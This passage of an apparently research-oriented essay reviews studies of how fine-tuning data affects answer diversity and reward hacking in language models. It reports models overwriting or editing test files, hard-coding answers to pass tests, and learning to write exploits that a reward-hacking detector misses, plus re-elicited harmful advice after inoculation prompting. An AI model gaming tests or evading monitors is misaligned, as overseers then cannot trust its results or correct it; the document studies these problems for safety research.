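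When any correct answer counts, a model can lose some of its ways of reaching one without lowering g. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the base and fine-tuned models all solved 94–97% of problems within 16 draws, although the base model was right in 56% of single draws and one fine-tuned model in 93%. Losing a method could still matter if it is the only one that works on a less familiar problem.

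The breadth of the demonstrations also mattered. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models removed 62% of its variety, averaged over 15 tasks. Further fine-tuning on answers from a wider range of sources reduced the loss to 38%. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model removed only about 7%. Hiding the written reasoning when the model answered did not restore the variety, so Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss is in the trained weights.

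Fine-tuning can also restore variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures variety by the chance that two draws are the same. In tests with four models, on three surveys and a collection of programs, ordinary fine-tuning moved this chance towards its level in the training data, whether the model had been too uniform or too varied.

This is compatible with the losses on MATH. A survey has many respondents for each question, but the direct-answer MATH data had one answer per problem, so a model that matched it would always give the same answer to a training problem. If a vetted panel's demonstrations all use one method, fine-tuning is likely to teach the model to use that method too. Keeping several acceptable answers to each prompt would reduce this risk but require more vetting.

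### Demonstrations close to the model's own answers

A model may learn more from another expert's demonstration than from the best expert's. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) proposes GRAPE, a method that collects several responses to each instruction and keeps the ones to which the model assigns the highest probability before fine-tuning.

Their controlled experiment used about 80,800 instructions in programming, mathematics and logic. Candidate responses came from an existing dataset and several larger models, and the researchers removed generated responses with wrong answers. The table gives the average score on programming and mathematics benchmarks after fine-tuning two of the models.

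| Responses used for fine-tuning | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 32.7 | 36.8 |
| Only from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest model | 32.7 | 38.8 |
| Random selection, three times as many | 32.7 | 31.7 |
| Most probable under the model itself | 36.3 | 41.5 |

In a second test on existing data for programming, mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, training on GRAPE's selection beat training on the full pool by up to 6.1 percentage points, though the full pool was 4.5 times as large. Zhang and colleagues think fine-tuning on unfamiliar responses distorts what the model learned in pretraining. In the robot experiments, Chen, Lessing and colleagues similarly found that some successful demonstrations used methods the robot couldn't copy reliably.

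If an authority replaces ordinary teachers' lesson plans with those of a few unusual experts, performance may therefore fall even if every expert plan is better. But the GRAPE results don't show the effect on repeated sampling, because the scores are based on single answers. Always training on the response most familiar to the model might make it more confident and lower its pass@N on hard problems.

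GRAPE also doesn't filter out exploits. A model that already tends to exploit a task gives exploits a high probability, so if one passes the correctness check, GRAPE may select it over an honest solution. It would be safer to have people reject exploits first, and then use GRAPE to select the remaining response with the highest probability under the model.

### When a correct answer is an exploit

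These experiments count answers that a checker accepts, so the measured p includes any exploits that pass. A base model's lead at large N comes from rare answers, so exploits could account for some of it.

Yue and colleagues checked for a mild form of this, in which wrong reasoning happens to end in the right number. They read the accepted solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the model trained by reinforcement learning had one for 23 of 25. On AIME problems, the counts were five of six and four of six. Lucky guesses therefore probably don't explain most of the base model's lead, though the samples are small.

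For programming, they argue that guesswork is very unlikely to produce a program that passes all the tests. That is reasonable when the model can't access the tests, but an agent that can read or edit them doesn't have to guess.

Formal proofs are a cleaner case, because a proof assistant checks every step and a lucky guess at the conclusion doesn't count. Chen, Raventós and colleagues fine-tuned five versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to write such proofs, one in the ordinary way and four in ways that kept more options open at each step. With 4,000 attempts each, the five versions together proved 62.2% of the test theorems from Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics. The ordinary version alone proved 57.0% with the same total of 20,000 attempts. On MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, the five together proved 43.6% and the ordinary version 39.5%. Greater variety here led to valid proofs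 of more theorems from the same number of attempts.

For tasks without such a checker, people have to sort the accepted answers into exploits and legitimate successes. The operator can then compare ε/g before and after fine-tuning, pooling counts from many problems where fine-tuning has made correct answers rare.

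## Experiments that keep exploit data but label it

Some experiments cast doubt on whether deleting exploits from the training data lowers the exploit rate ε, as designers expect, and whether it does so with the fewest drawbacks, as they usually expect. In one, a model exploited a task more often after training on answers that contained no exploits. Others kept the unwanted examples in the data but labeled them, so that the model could learn from them without imitating them by default.

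### Clean answers that raised the exploit rate

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with a few tests in each prompt, one of which was wrong. A program could pass all the tests only by treating the wrong one as a special case, which counted as an exploit.

Azarbal and colleagues generated the training data by telling the model to pass the tests even if that took a special case. With this instruction, 28% of its answers were exploits. They drew ten answers to each problem, selected answers without exploits and removed any exploits that remained, which left 146 answers. They then fine-tuned the model on these answers without the instruction in the prompts.

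After fine-tuning on the vetted answers with the instruction removed from the prompts, the model used exploits significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. Training on the same answers lowered the exploit rate when the prompts kept the instruction used to generate them.

The likely cause is the written reasoning that came with each program. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. One passage discussed adding a condition to satisfy the wrong tests, but the program that followed was correct. The filter checked only the final program, so training also reinforced this attention to the tests.

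Another possible cause is subliminal learning, in which a model passes a trait to a copy of itself through patterns unrelated to the meaning of the text. To test this, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. The exploit rate rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had used exploits often before training. In every model, the rate ended higher without the instruction than with it. Subliminal learning can't explain all of this, though it may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

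One reader of the post suspected that the language model judging the answers had missed some exploits. Azarbal replied that a manual check had found two or three, which were removed before training, and that the effect had first appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Another reader suggested training on the programs without the reasoning, which would test the explanation directly. The researchers agreed, but the post doesn't report such a test. The post covers only this task and its multiple-choice version, and its authors say the effect is almost certainly not why leading models use exploits today.

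*Steering RL Training* reports a related effect in reinforcement learning. The experiments trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems in a setting where its code could overwrite the function that ran the tests. Without countermeasures, about 79% of the trained model's answers were exploits. In some runs, perfect labels excluded every exploit from training, yet the exploit rate still rose from almost zero to 0.9%. Some answers solved the problem correctly and also overwrote the test function. These did not count as exploits, so training kept reinforcing them, and attempts to overwrite the tests became more common.

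### What this does to the break-even condition

The break-even condition requires a larger cut in ε than in the good-enough mass g. A designer can count the exploits deleted from the data, but can't tell from that count how many the trained model will produce. In the invented base used earlier, ε is 2% and g is 8%, so exploits are one in five of the answers that reach the target. If a filter deletes every exploit from the data and lowers g to 6%, the result still depends on how training changes ε.

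| Exploit rate after training | Exploits among answers that reach the target |
|---|---|
| 0%, as the deletions suggest | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 1.5% | 20% |
| 3% | 33% |

At 1.5%, the filter has achieved nothing, and at 3% it has made the selected answers worse.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, measured how the share of exploits in the training data affects the exploit rate. Their models solve arithmetic puzzles by editing two program files, one with the puzzle and one with the tests, and can exploit the task by changing either. The researchers fine-tuned several models on solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, then used reinforcement learning to train them to pass the tests.

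The researchers first kept all 15,599 solutions that passed the tests, about 1.2% of which were exploits. Right after fine-tuning, the models' exploit rates were close to zero, so an audit at that point would have found almost nothing wrong. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used exploits in 96% of its answers.

Khalifa and colleagues then varied the share of exploits in sets of 2,000 solutions. Cutting the share from 20% to 10% made little difference to the final exploit rate in any of three small models. At 5%, the rate ended at about 19% in one model and 40% in another, compared with 45–52% at the higher shares. In the third model, it still reached about 80%, but later. Cutting the exploits to a quarter therefore lowered the final rate by less than a factor of three, even in the model where it fell most.

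Removing every exploit from the demonstrations doesn't prevent a model from finding one. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wasn't fine-tuned on any solutions, yet after reinforcement learning it used exploits in about 60% of its answers. It changed the puzzle's target number to match a sum it could compute. The 7B model had almost always changed the tests instead, an exploit that was in its demonstrations and that training had reinforced.

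### Conditional training

Conditional training keeps the unwanted examples but puts one marker in front of them and a different marker in front of the rest. The model learns to predict text given its marker. The operator later starts each prompt with the marker for good text, so the model continues with the kind of text that followed that marker in training. *Decision Transformer* uses the same idea, with a desired total reward in place of the marker.

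With perfect labels and perfect learning, the marked model would have the same base distribution as a model trained on the good examples alone. In practice, the unwanted examples can teach grammar, facts or programming, which may keep g higher. But conditional training has no advantage over deletion when the labeller misses an exploit, because deletion leaves the exploit in the data and conditional training marks it as good text.

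Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared the two methods in models with 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.32 billion tokens. They tried to reduce toxic text, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the language's official style guide. For filtering, they deleted the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the rest to reach the same number of tokens.

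On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, text from the ordinary model averaged 0.0141 and text from the conditional model averaged 0.0011. Filtering came first or second at reducing unwanted text in all three tasks, and it beat conditional training on code style.

The difference in capability depends on the measure. Korbak and colleagues compared each model's predictions with those of GPT-3, or of OpenAI's Codex for code. By this measure, filtering reduced capability more than any other method on the personal-information and code-style tasks. The gap was smaller when they fine-tuned the toxicity and personal-information models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

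| Pretraining method | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |

These differences are about as large as the variation between fine-tuning runs. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, only the filtered model matched the ordinarily trained model at pass@100. That result is the closest to a measurement of coverage, and it favours deletion. But bad layout is unlike most exploits because a programmer loses nothing by avoiding it.

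The comparison also varies granularity, since conditional training marked single sentences or lines while filtering removed whole documents. Korbak and colleagues found that markers worked much better on short segments than on whole documents, and Rathi and Radford found that deleting tokens does less damage than deleting documents. Some of conditional training's advantage may come from finer labels rather than from keeping the unwanted text.

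Conditional training worked best when used from the start of pretraining. For personal information, the average score was 0.0013 with markers throughout and 0.0018 when the researchers introduced them only for the second half.

### Asking for the exploit during training

Inoculation prompting uses an ordinary instruction as the label. The designer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leaves it out when using the model. If the prompt already asks for an exploit, the model can learn to exploit on request without becoming more likely to do so unasked. Azarbal and colleagues did the opposite when they removed such a request.

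In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four fine-tuning settings. In one, every training answer was a program that passed the visible test by returning a fixed value. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B with four different prompts requesting such programs. With two of the prompts, the model solved more new problems correctly than before training, even though the training data contained no honest solutions. When half of the training answers were honest, the model improved with all four prompts.

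Deletion would have left no data in the first case, so inoculation prompting is most useful where vetted examples are scarce. It also doesn't require a label for each example, since the designer can add the same request to all of them. Adding the request to datasets without unwanted behaviour did not significantly reduce performance on the trained tasks, though it weakened instruction following in one of two tests.

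The results depended heavily on wording. In a setting meant to reduce a model's agreement with wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Requests that made the original model show the behaviour more often tended to work better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But no request made Qwen-2-7B produce exploits before training, so this method of choosing a request failed in that case. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a similar problem with harmful advice, perhaps because the original models refused the requests.

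Wichers and colleagues also saw signs in two of the settings that longer training weakens the protection. Inoculation made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave when asked.

Later work shows that the behaviour remains easy to bring back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad medical, financial, legal, security and sports advice, which can also make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. During training, a prompt described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards, the 7-billion-parameter models gave these harmful answers 1.2% of the time without a prompt and 48.1% of the time with the malicious prompt.

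Milder prompts, such as requests for risky advice, also raised the rate. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on insecure code with the malicious prompt, and a prompt about writing secure code then brought back some of its harmful answers. An operator can't reliably predict such triggers from their wording. For the 7-billion-parameter models, Kwon and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.67 between a prompt's effect and its similarity in meaning to the training prompt, and 0.89 when they instead compared the model's internal activity under the two prompts.

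Kwon and colleagues cite 2026 work by Dubiński and colleagues in which mixing harmful examples with harmless ones, or fine-tuning on harmless ones afterwards, also left unwanted behaviour that certain prompts could trigger.

Azarbal describes a related method for reinforcement learning called recontextualization. The model writes answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and the designer then trains it on those answers under a more permissive prompt. This reinforces good behaviour in a context that allows bad behaviour.

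### Deleting compared with labelling

Deleting exploits removes little data when they are rare. Removing every exploit from the 15,599 o4-mini solutions that Khalifa and colleagues used would have left more than 15,400.

*Steering RL Training* tested deletion, penalties for exploits and inoculation prompting in the same setting. Results with inoculation prompting varied widely between runs. Some ended with few exploits, while in others the model learned the exploit almost completely. The most protective prompt described the loophole explicitly, but it also reduced programming performance the most.

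A penalty labels an exploit too, since the model still trains on the exploit but with a reward that makes it less likely. With perfect labels, penalties kept the exploit rate at about zero, slightly better than deletion did. Models trained with either method programmed better than models trained without the loophole, which surprised the experimenters.

With imperfect labels, penalties prevented exploits more reliably than deletion but led to lower performance. Across all levels of label accuracy, exploits exceeded 20% in four runs with deletion and one with penalties. At equal label accuracy, performance was about 2.3% better with deletion, probably because mistakenly penalizing good code discourages the model from writing it, rather than just wasting an example.

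Penalties can also fail when the model learns to avoid detection. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained the same model with ten random seeds and penalized answers that a detector flagged. In most runs, the model still learned the exploit because it learned to write versions that the detector missed. Simulated detectors with random errors worked as well or better, even when they were less accurate, because random errors leave no pattern for the model to learn.

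### Strict selection from a labelled base

A labelled exploit stays in the support, so strict selection may still pick it, though a deleted one can also return when the model generalises. The risk depends on how large ε remains when the operator asks for good answers, and on how those exploits rank on the proxy. If ε were 1.2%, the rate of harmful answers that Kwon and colleagues measured without a prompt, Taylor's bound would be 24% at q = 5% and would exceed 100% at q = 1%.

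Long tasks may add another risk, because a model's earlier output becomes part of its prompt. In a few draws, the model might write something that resembles the training request and then continue with an exploit. If the exploit scores well, selection would favour those draws. This is a conjecture, but the triggers described above make it plausible.

None of these studies took a fixed model trained on labelled exploits, selected its outputs strictly by a proxy, and compared the number of exploits with the number of legitimate successes. Korbak and colleagues came close with two tests, one measuring the expected maximum toxicity among 25 samples and the other using a second model to search for harmful prompts over ten rounds. Conditional training kept a large advantage over ordinary training in both, but scores in the search were still rising after the tenth round. Both tests selected for the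 harm itself, and neither counted good answers. Reinforcement learning in *Countdown-Code* selects by a proxy, and the researchers could count both exploits and legitimate solutions, but the training changes the base model as it selects.

The *Countdown-Code* puzzles would suit a direct test, because a program can check both whether an answer passes the tests and whether it solves the puzzle. An experimenter could start with a set of solutions in which 10% are exploits, then fine-tune copies of one model on four versions of this set, each with the same number of solutions. The first version would leave the exploits unlabeled, the second would replace them with honest solutions, the third would label them, and the fourth would add a request for an exploit to their prompts.

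The experimenter would then draw 10,000 answers from every model to each of 200 puzzles, half of which would be harder than any in the training data. With two million answers per model, even an exploit rate of 0.01% would yield about 200 exploits. A separate reward model would rank the answers to each puzzle, since ranking them by whether they pass the tests would produce too many ties. The experimenter could then compute the number of exploits per honest solution at q = 10%, 1% and 0.1%, separately for the familiar and the harder puzzles. Repeating the draws with prompts that resemble the marker or the request would show how much of any advantage depends on the prompt.
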